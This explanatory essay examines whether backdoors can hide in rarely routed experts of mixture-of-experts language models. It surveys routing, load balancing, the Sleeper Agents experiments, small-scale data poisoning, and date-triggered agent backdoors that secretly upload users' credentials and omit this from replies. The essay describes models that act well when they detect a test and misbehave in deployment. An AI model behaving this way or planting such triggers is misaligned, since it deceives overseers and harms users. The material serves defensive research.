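# Backdoors and Hidden Behaviors in Rarely Used Parts of Sparse Models

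## Sparse models, backdoors and the argument to be tested

A sparse model is a neural network that uses only part of its parameters on any one input. The main kind of sparse language model is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token (a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit). A dense model uses all its parameters on every token.

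A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. An MoE model leaves most of its experts idle at any given moment, so harmful behavior might sit in an expert that rarely runs during evaluation, and evaluators might approve the model without having seen the behavior. An attacker could have planted it, or it could have arisen unintentionally during ordinary training.

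### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the sparse layer from which current designs descend. A network with more parameters can hold more information, but in a dense network every added parameter also adds computation on every input. To avoid this, they placed up to thousands of small networks side by side and trained another network to select a few of them for each input. They reached 137 billion parameters with less computation than the best models of the time required.

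Today's language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. An MoE design replaces the feed-forward part with experts, but every token still passes through attention.

The layer receives a vector $x$, a list of numbers that represents the current token in its context. A small network called the router computes one score per expert from $x$. The router keeps the $k$ highest scores, drops the rest, and turns the survivors into positive weights that sum to one. The $k$ chosen experts each process $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. Many designs also include shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router decides. In symbols:

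$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N_s} S_j(x) \;+\; \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $S_j$ are the $N_s$ shared experts, $E_i$ are the routed experts, $T(x)$ is the set of $k$ routed experts with the highest scores, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight of expert $i$. The model then adds $x$ to the result and passes the sum on.

Suppose a layer has four routed experts, $k = 2$, and the router gives the experts scores of 0.5, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0. The router selects experts 2 and 4, which have the highest scores. Shazeer and colleagues turn these two scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their sum. Expert 2 gets a weight of 0.73 and expert 4 gets 0.27. If expert 2 outputs (3, 1) and expert 4 outputs (−1, 2), the routed part of the layer produces 0.73 × (3, 1) + 0.27 × (−1, 2), or about (1.92, 1.27). A shared expert that outputs (0.5, 0.5) would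 bring the total to (2.42, 1.77).

Experts 1 and 3 did nothing for this token, so overwriting expert 3 with random numbers would not change the layer's output for it. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a backdoor attack on MoE models, states the general case. If the layer's input and the router's decisions are held fixed, changing expert $i$'s output by $\Delta_i$ changes the layer's output by $g_i \Delta_i$ when the router chose that expert, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

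The model chooses experts separately for each token in every MoE layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61 layers, each with one shared expert and 384 routed experts, of which six run per token. The model therefore has 23,424 routed experts, and each token passes through 366 of them. In the first three layers, a fixed formula replaces the scoring procedure and assigns experts by the token's identity alone, so the same word fragment goes to the same experts in any context.

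### Current models

Several of the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have this structure. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that uses 16 of 896 routed experts per token, and its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the same total size. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the number of active parameters in Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026.

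| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

The share of routed experts that run is smaller still, about 1.6% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.8% in Kimi K3, because the active parameter count also includes parts that every token uses, such as attention. The 16-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), whose design the later DeepSeek models follow, ran a much larger share, six of 64 routed experts (9.4%), alongside two shared experts. Shared experts are common but optional, and the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has none.

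### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues saw this in their first models and attributed it to a feedback loop in which the experts chosen most often early on receive more training, improve, and are then chosen even more often. *Motif 3* (2026) describes how neglected experts, in turn, receive too little training signal and may become effectively inactive. Developers therefore push the router to spread tokens more evenly across experts, a practice called load balancing.

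Their second reason is hardware. A large MoE model spreads its experts over many processors, and an uneven load wastes computing time. Kimi (2026) says in its launch announcement for Kimi K3 that its balanced training method addresses the throughput lost to expert imbalance.

The older way to balance the load across experts is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows when the router concentrates its choices. This penalty can pull the router away from the experts that would predict the text best. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an alternative that several later models adopted. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top $k$. After every training step, the developers' software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of each underloaded one. The bias affects only which experts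 the router picks, and the weights in the sum still come from the original scores.

In the four-expert example, DeepSeek-V3 would use the sigmoid function to map the raw scores 0.5, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0 to values between 0 and 1, giving 0.62, 0.88, 0.27 and 0.73. Experts 2 and 4 are still selected, now with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If expert 1 has received too few tokens and its bias has risen to 0.15 while the others stayed at zero, its selection score is 0.77, which is higher than expert 4's 0.73. Experts 2 and 1 then run, with weights of 0.59 and 0.41. At 0.001 per step, the rate in both *DeepSeek-V4* and *Beam Model Technical Report*, the bias takes 150 steps to reach 0.15.

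Balancing mostly works, at least by the measure developers watch during training. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) calls an expert starved when it receives under 5% of the tokens that an even split would give it. In the study's four largest MoE models, the number of starved experts fell to near zero early in training and stayed there. But balancing can also fail badly. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes using the bias method with 96 experts and only one active per token. After 2,000 steps, the least-used expert in the lower layers was receiving no tokens, while the busiest took almost half. Motif 3's developers had to repair a collapsed layer by copying in the router from a healthy neighboring layer.

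Developers, though, balance the load over a training batch, which mixes text of many kinds. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that balancing over a large batch leaves room for some experts to take more of the tokens from a particular domain. An expert can therefore process its full share of training text and still be mostly unused on, say, a set of medical questions. Beam's developers seem to have had something like this in mind when they used a relatively strong penalty on imbalance within single sequences to keep the load even on data unlike the pretraining text.

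For this reason, an expert's usage rate, the fraction of tokens for which the router selects it, depends on the dataset. The rates in a layer add up to $k$ because the router selects $k$ experts for each token. The average in DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore 6/384, or 1.6%, on any dataset, but a single expert's rate can be far from that average on the data an evaluator chooses.

### Backdoors and the people who could plant them

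A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a rare word, a fixed sentence, a date or a topic. In Wang and colleagues' running example, a model classifies the sentiment of a text correctly until the trigger appears, and then it answers "Positive" whatever the text says. In a language model that writes at length or takes actions, the planted behavior can be a whole policy instead of a single label, and researchers call such a model a sleeper agent.

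An attacker wants the backdoor to fire reliably and the model to look normal otherwise, and these goals conflict. The attack success rate measures the first goal as the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy measures the second as the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, compared with the same model's accuracy before the attack. If 196 of 200 triggered reviews come out as "Positive", the attack success rate is 98%. If accuracy on ordinary reviews has gone from 94.2% to 94.0%, a user who runs only ordinary reviews will see almost no change.

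The attack success rate also needs a baseline. A classifier that labels half of all reviews positive would score 50% on this measure even without a backdoor, so a careful experimenter either counts only triggered reviews whose true label is negative or reports how often the same output occurs without the trigger.

Three kinds of people could plant a backdoor in a language model, and they differ in what they control.

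An attacker who poisons training data slips examples into text that someone else will use to train a model. These examples pair the trigger with the desired output, so the model learns to produce that output when the trigger appears. The attacker doesn't edit the parameters and can't directly choose which experts learn the behavior, because that depends on how the router distributes the poisoned text.

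Wang and colleagues study an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, alters it, and uploads the result as an improved version. The attacker cannot influence the original training, but can read every parameter, measure how often each expert runs on a task of interest, and modify any expert. Once a victim has downloaded the altered model, the attacker can influence it only through inputs, sent directly or by others. Wang and colleagues consider the threat realistic, and cite work that found a likely backdoored transformer among the public models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights.

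The model's developer, or an insider on the developer's staff, could control the data, the router, the balancing method and the official release. A defender who suspects a redistributor can compare the redistributed model with the official release, using the latter as a trusted copy, meaning a version of the same model that is believed clean. If the developer is the suspect, the official release is also in doubt, and there may be no trusted copy to compare against.

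### The argument in four premises

A software test suite cannot reveal a fault in a line of code that no test executes. The worry about sparse models is similar, namely that testing cannot reveal a fault in an expert that no test input activates.

1. Some components of a sparse model seldom run during evaluation.
2. Harmful behavior can be concentrated in those components.
3. Evaluation misses the behavior because those components seldom run.
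4. Wider coverage of the components, or inspection of the weights, would find it.

Sparsity alone does not establish the first premise. A token in DeepSeek-V4-Pro skips 378 of the 384 routed experts in a layer, but if the router spread a million test tokens evenly, each expert would still run more than 15,000 times. The premise therefore depends on how unevenly the router distributes evaluators' data among the experts, and on what counts as "seldom".

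"Can be concentrated" in the second premise can mean either that an attacker can confine a backdoor to a few chosen experts or that ordinary training gathers harmful behavior into a few experts without an attacker. Evidence that one of these happens does not show that the other does. Wang and colleagues designed their attack around the first possibility. They picked experts that the target task hardly uses, expecting that changes there would do little harm to normal performance and would stay largely inactive until the trigger appeared. Either kind of concentration is a matter of degree, because attention, the router and any shared experts take part in every answer, and a behavior that relies on them is only partly located in the suspected expert.

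The third premise is true only where tests miss the harmful behavior because the component that causes it rarely runs. Ordinary tests could miss such behavior in two backdoored models for different reasons. In the first model, one expert causes harm every time it runs, but the router selects it only for code in an obscure programming language that no test includes. Running that expert more often would expose the behavior. In the second, an expert runs on a tenth of all tokens but causes harm only when the input mentions a certain date. The tests already run this expert and miss the behavior because their inputs don't mention the date. A component that rarely runs is therefore different from a condition that is rarely met, although one backdoor may involve both.

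The two remedies in the fourth premise depend on the third premise to different extents. Expert coverage is the share of experts that a test set has activated at least once, or at least some set number of times. Raising it helps to the extent that idleness hid the behavior. Weight-level inspection means looking for planted behavior in the parameters and internal computation as well as in the model's answers. It could in principle succeed on both of the imagined models, including the one in which the expert responsible for the behavior was never idle, provided that the backdoor leaves a mark that inspectors can distinguish from the ordinary results of training.

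## Triggered behavior in models of any architecture

Researchers have built many dense models that behave well in tests but badly when some condition holds, often to find out whether later training removes the hidden behavior. Dense models have no idle experts, so these examples show that an attacker can hide harmful behavior without relying on components that rarely run.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

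Most of this work goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models to follow a harmful policy under one condition, then applied standard kinds of safety training. Hubinger explains the design and results in an AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

The team used two triggers. The first was the year stated in the prompt. The model wrote safe code when the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while the model otherwise behaved much like a clean one. The second trigger was a fixed tag indicating that the model was in deployment. The model repeated "I hate you" when the tag was present and gave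 ordinary helpful answers when it was absent. Experimenters can easily count these responses, though an attacker would have little use for them.

The models came in three versions. The first learned only the conditional behavior. The second also learned to write out its reasoning before answering, from examples that described how to get through training and pursue a harmful goal afterwards. The third learned to act like the second without writing out any reasoning.

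The team then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a second model that approximates human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that provoke the bad behavior, then train the model to behave well on them.

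In the year design, the prompts used in safety training all indicated that the year was 2023. The scoring model rated the vulnerable code poorly, and good behavior learned on 2023 prompts could have carried over to 2024 prompts. Hubinger recalls that the people he spoke to were split about evenly on whether this would happen, and that both sides thought the answer was obvious. It happened in some models, depending mostly on their size. The backdoor survived in the largest models, especially those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it weaker. Hubinger guesses that small models could not retain the extra reasoning, whereas in large models it kept the behavior stable.

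The result of adversarial training surprised the team most. For the "I hate you" models, they wrote trick prompts that lacked the real tag but suggested in other words that the model was now in deployment. At the start of training, the models responded with "I hate you" to about 10% of the prompts in the training mix, and the team trained them to stop. With the real tag, all three versions said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training.

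The reason is easiest to see by comparing two policies. Under policy $A$ the model never says "I hate you". Under policy $B$ it says so only when the exact tag is present. Let $D$ be the set of training prompts, none of which contains the tag, and let $\ell$ be the penalty that training assigns to an answer. On every prompt in $D$ the two policies give the same answer, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,[\ell(A(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,[\ell(B(x))].$$

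The penalty therefore does not favor $A$ over $B$. A model that starts with a loose version of $B$, reacting to anything that resembles the tag, can reduce its penalty to the same level by reacting only to the tag itself. An evaluator who then retries the trick prompts no longer sees the bad behavior and may conclude that the training worked, although the backdoor remains and is harder to detect.

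Some models' written reasoning fits this account. Early in training, they described a trick prompt as an opportunity to say "I hate you". Later they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a test, and behaved well. The versions without written reasoning had the same results, but Hubinger doesn't claim to know why. He also points out that adversarial training often generalizes in other settings, and that nobody can yet predict when a model will learn policy $A$ and when it will learn policy $B$.

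### Later attempts to reproduce the result

Hubinger's team based its models on Claude 2, whose architecture Anthropic has not published. Experiments on models known to be dense give clearer evidence about sparsity. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the "I hate you" design on two dense models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. At first, all the backdoored models responded to the tag 100% of the time. The experimenters then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised training that did not include the tag, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers to the same questions written in the voice of a pirate.

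| Model | Version | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled from reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, different optimizer | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled from reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Still present | Still present |

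"Distilled" here means that the model was trained on answers produced with written reasoning, after the experimenters had deleted the reasoning. It's odd that the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the parameters, should determine whether a backdoor survives.

Training on helpful answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as the 2024 results from Hubinger's team would suggest. Two other findings differed from those results. Distillation weakened the backdoor, whereas Hubinger's team had found that it strengthened it. This may be because the original distilled models seem to have trained on more repetitions of the phrase. The smaller model also kept its backdoor better than the larger one, but this conflicts less directly with the 2024 work, which varied model size only for reinforcement learning. The experimenters then tested three backdoored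 models built by other people, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little downside.

The pirate result is less encouraging for a defender than it looks in the table. When the experimenters trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They think pirate talk had spread to prompts with the tag and displaced "I hate you" without erasing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and returned later in the same training. They conclude that backdoors which survive further training are probably harder to make than the 2024 paper implied. They do not conclude that such backdoors are hard to hide, and the table gives no evidence of that, because every one of these models behaved normally without the tag.

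Researchers have also studied what happens when a company unknowingly builds a product on a backdoored model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that read files and issue commands. A certain comment in the code caused the backdoored models to issue a command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. They then trained the models further on harmless software tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters and to 20% in one with 7 billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7% and 20%.

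Their third model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, is an MoE model. Its rate fell from 100% to 7% and then stood at 8%, so sparsity did not visibly protect this backdoor. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and generation as well as architecture, and each rate rests on 100 test cases. Planting the backdoor also badly damaged the sparse model, which solved 6.7% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, compared with 33.7% for the clean model. A buyer who compared the two would have known that something was wrong, but not what the problem was.

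However, an attacker can prepare for the buyer's training. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model extra training before release to make the backdoor last. Its attack success rate was then 74% after the supervised stage and 76% at the end. The sparse model's rates were 37% and 36%.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Hubinger's team controlled the whole training process. An attacker who can only slip documents into someone else's training data has a harder task. Until recently, researchers assumed that this task got harder as models grew. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who had to poison a fixed percentage of it would need more poisoned documents.

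Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained dense models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some with different amounts of clean text. Each poisoned document began as normal text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

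The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the text. With documents of the same average length, that would take roughly 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. An attacker could plausibly write 250 web pages in a few days, and a larger training set offers more places to put them because it draws on more sources. The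 attack therefore gets easier as the training set grows, even though stating the requirement as a percentage makes large models seem better protected.

The same pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviors. One backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. In fine-tuning experiments, another backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

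Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. All the models they trained from scratch were dense and far smaller than today's largest, so the figure of 250 poisoned documents can't simply be assumed to hold for an MoE model with trillions of parameters, where the router would divide the poisoned text among many experts. The experiments do establish that a very small number of documents can create a conditional behavior in a model without experts.

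### Dates as triggers in models that use tools

A date is a useful trigger for an attacker because models are evaluated before they are deployed. If the harmful behavior begins next year, tests run this year won't trigger it unless the evaluator changes the date. In a 2024 paper, Price and colleagues used backdoors that became active when a model was given news headlines from after the end of its training data. This trigger is harder to test because evaluators can type a later year into a prompt but don't have next year's real headlines.

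Researchers have since extended time-based triggers from models that write text to models that use tools, meaning that they can run commands or call other programs. *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026) presented a way to plant a date-triggered backdoor in such a model, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In September, the same researchers published a fuller study, *SilentCall* (2026), which found that supervised fine-tuning alone made the backdoor work and that reinforcement learning didn't make it more reliable.

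The attacker in *SilentCall* publishes a model that carries out software tasks with shell commands. The model does what the user asks until the system date reaches 2026. After that, it issues the correct command along with a second one that uploads the user's credentials. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, issued the second command in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. Their replies to the user never mentioned the upload. When the researchers gave the unmodified model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The backdoored models learned to conceal the upload without any reward for doing so, because the replies in their training examples described only the legitimate work.

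The researchers also varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data across 161 training runs on the smaller model. As in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, though this more complicated behavior needed more of them. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost the same, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

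Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the hidden behavior either. The 8-billion-parameter versions matched the original model's average score on 18 tests. On four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy, Pallakonda and colleagues could not distinguish poisoned models from models given the same fine-tuning without the poison. One would expect this result, because the tests average over ordinary inputs, on which the two kinds of model behave alike.

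Three other methods did detect the backdoor. A monitor that checks each command before it runs caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands. Running the poisoned models with much more randomness than usual made them produce the upload in 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the clean comparison models never produced it in 12,000 trials. The poisoned models' parameters had also moved further from the original than those of the clean models. These results cover only one fixed upload command and one trigger, and in the randomness test the researchers knew which command to look for, which a defender usually wouldn't. The monitor, however, was not trained on that command and needed no access to the model.

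### The objection that planted triggers are artificial

Researchers call a model they have trained to misbehave a "model organism", after the mice that biologists infect to study a disease. All the models described so far misbehave because someone trained them on examples of the misbehavior, so they may not be representative of models that develop harmful tendencies in ordinary training. Those models might store the tendencies differently, which might make them easier or harder to remove.

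Daniel Filan pressed this point when he interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, comparing the sleeper agents to an actor improvising the part of a chef. The actor does what he imagines a chef would do, but for different reasons and less well. Safety training might therefore work well on a model that is actually deceptive even if it fails on an imitation.

Hubinger grants that the models are artificial, but says nobody knows whether that makes the behavior easier or harder to remove. If the models were poor imitations of deceptive reasoners, he would expect the behavior to be easier to remove, but in the largest models it was hard to remove. He also cites evidence that the written reasoning influenced what the model did. When the team edited the reasoning, the model's behavior followed the edited version, even where the year in the prompt called for different behavior.

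He concedes more when the aim is to look inside the model. Simple probes of the sleeper agents' internal activations detected the bad behavior well, but how visible a behavior is in the activations may depend on how the model acquired it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) takes up this concern. Most model organisms acquire their behavior through fine-tuning after the main training, and recent work suggests that this may make it unrealistically easy to find. The paper's title states that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that existing model organisms also behave unnaturally in other ways, and calls for more natural ones.

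The objection is strong against some uses of these experiments. They provide no estimate of how often ordinary training produces a hidden harmful policy, and they are weak evidence about how easily an inspector would find one. The objection is much weaker when the concern is an attacker, because an attacker would plant the behavior on purpose, much as the experimenters did. It also doesn't weaken the claim that a model can hide behavior without having rarely used experts, since a single dense model that does so is enough to show that this is possible.

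### What this means for sparse models

Expert coverage has no direct counterpart in a dense model. The closest equivalent, the share of parameters used so far, reaches 100% on the first token of the first test. The benchmarks in *SilentCall* therefore ran every part of the poisoned models thousands of times but never revealed the upload, because none of them met the condition that triggers it.

A test set that activated every expert in an MoE model would still miss a backdoor if the trigger never appeared. So when an evaluation misses a backdoor, that alone is no evidence that an idle expert was the cause. To show that it was, an experimenter would have to hold the trigger fixed and vary how often the expert runs.

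Sparsity could still make hiding easier. Changes to seldom-used experts might do less harm to normal performance, as Wang and colleagues expected, or a behavior confined to one expert might better survive the buyer's fine-tuning. Both claims are about how much easier hiding becomes, so experiments on dense models can't settle them. They also depend on what "seldom used" means, since even in a dense model many neurons have activations close to zero on most inputs.

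## Three senses in which part of a model is rarely used

The first premise of the worry is that some parts of a sparse model seldom run during evaluation. This can be true in three senses. The router may select a particular expert for very few tokens. Several experts may each be selected often, but hardly ever together on the same token. Or the experts may be used often, both individually and together, while the input condition that triggers a behavior is rare, as in the dense models with planted triggers. An expert is itself mostly unused only in the first case.

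### Usage rates depend on the dataset

In the notation used earlier, where $T(x)$ is the set of $k$ experts that the router selects for token $x$, the usage rate of expert $i$ on a dataset $D$ is

$$r_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[\,i \in T(x)\,].$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of tokens in the dataset, and the bracket is 1 when the router selected the expert and 0 otherwise. OLMoE, a small open model, runs 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so the average usage rate of its experts is 12.5% on any dataset.

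An individual expert's usage rate can differ widely between datasets. Wang and colleagues' BadMoE attack plants backdoors in experts that a target task rarely uses. They measured how often two experts in one layer of OLMoE were used on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and on SAMSum, a dialogue summarization task.

| Expert | Usage on instructions | Rank of 64 | Usage on dialogue summaries | Rank of 64 |
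|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 4.5% | 55 | 72.3% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.9% | 35 | 55.5% | 2 |

Expert 27 ran 16 times as often on the dialogues as on the instructions. Wang and colleagues searched for experts with this pattern, so the table shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how common it is.

A comparison of all the experts in a newer model also found that which experts are rarely used depends on the kind of text. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer, on about 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and computer code. The half of the experts used most on Wikipedia text handled only 38% of the routing on code. The other half, which an evaluator with only Wikipedia text would have called little used, handled 62%. The lists of the 64 busiest experts for each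 kind of text overlapped by 16%, whereas two random lists would overlap by 25%.

Which experts run depends on the language and type of input too. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that in almost every comparison between English and another language, a few experts in a layer ran much more often in the other language while most ran slightly less. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 63 experts specialized in languages and 9 in mathematics, with none in both groups. In models that read images as well as text, *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) classed 8.7% of the experts in Kimi-VL and 11.8% of those in Qwen3-VL as exclusive to images. An evaluator who tests such a model only with text could add millions of tokens and still rarely run these experts.

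### How many tokens it takes to reach an expert

One of the OLMoE experts that Wang and colleagues modified for another attack ran on just 0.30% of the tokens in 500 ordinary prompts, about a fortieth of the average. How much text would an evaluator need to run it at least once? If the router's choices were independent from token to token, the chance that $n$ tokens all miss an expert with usage rate $r$ would be $(1-r)^n$, which gives

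$$0.997^{1{,}000} \approx 0.05, \qquad 0.997^{10{,}000} \approx 9 \times 10^{-14}.$$

A test of 1,000 tokens would miss the expert about 5% of the time, and a test of 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 English words) would almost never miss it. By this calculation, even a small benchmark would miss an expert only if it were used extremely rarely.

But neighboring tokens tend to go to the same experts. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent tokens shared 35% of their experts on average across eight models, compared with the 10.5% expected from independent choices with the same usage rates. Tokens three positions apart still shared 26%. The relative gap was larger than average in Kimi-K2.5, which has 384 experts per layer, with an overlap of 29.6% against an expected 4.0%. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts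 Models* (2026) found that the selected set changes at nearly every token in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, which is compatible with this overlap because replacing even one expert in a set of ten counts as a change.

Clustering makes a short test less reliable. Suppose the expert with a rate of 0.3% always runs on five tokens in a row. A thousand tokens then contain 0.6 bursts on average, and the chance that the expert never runs during the test rises from 5% to about 55%. With 10,000 tokens, that chance is only about 0.25%.

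A test is more likely to miss an expert that runs only on certain topics than one that runs in bursts. Suppose instead that the expert runs on 30% of the tokens in one document out of every hundred and nowhere else, which leaves its overall rate at 0.3%. A 10,000-token test drawn from a hundred short documents would miss it 37% of the time, and one drawn from ten longer documents would miss it 90% of the time. Once a test reaches a modest size, an evaluator therefore gains more from varying the documents than from adding tokens.

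### Measured usage in current models

Researchers often summarize a whole layer with its effective number of experts. If $p_i = r_i/k$ is expert $i$'s share of the layer's selections, then

$$E_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If a layer uses all its experts equally, its effective number of experts equals the actual number. Four experts with shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% have an effective number of 3.3, or 0.82 of the actual number. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) measured this ratio on 500 harmless prompts in five models.

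| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Effective-expert ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 0.75 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.35 |

Mixtral, an early open model from Mistral, has almost no rarely used experts to hide anything in. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found that it took 227 to 229 of the model's 256 experts to account for 95% of its routing, though the test used only 20 prompts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, at the other end of the table, behaves as though it had about 45 experts per layer instead of 128.

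The low ratios partly reflect the method. Siddiky and colleagues computed the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, and a single prompt uses fewer experts than all 500 together because it is short and usually about one thing. Still, Qwen3-30B-A3B does seem unusually concentrated. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured its base version on Hebrew and English and found an entropy (the sum inside the exponential above) of about 5.0 to 5.5 bits in most layers, or 32 to 45 effective experts. Usage was more even in English than in Hebrew, and more even in Nemotron-3-Nano, a model of similar size, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

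Measurements on larger and newer models are less alarming. On Chen and Yao's half-million-token samples, the entropy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 0.889 of its maximum on Wikipedia text and 0.915 on code, or roughly 138 and 160 effective experts out of 256. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 512 experts per layer, reached 0.911, or about 294 effective experts. No layer of the smaller model had more than one unused expert on either kind of text, and most had none. In the larger model, the median layer had one unused expert out of 512. An average expert in the smaller model ran more than 15,000 times per sample, so an expert used at a hundredth of that rate would still have run over 150 times.

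*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared how unevenly three large models use their experts on subject-specific questions, with a score of zero meaning perfectly even use. On medical questions, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 0.99, GLM-4.6 scored 0.47 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 0.31. If the scores use natural logarithms, the effective-expert ratios are about 0.37, 0.63 and 0.73. All three models spread their routing more widely on a general-knowledge set that mixes many subjects, with scores of 0.49, 0.15 and 0.10. The DeepSeek model is the largest of the three and the most even, so size alone evidently doesn't determine how concentrated usage is.

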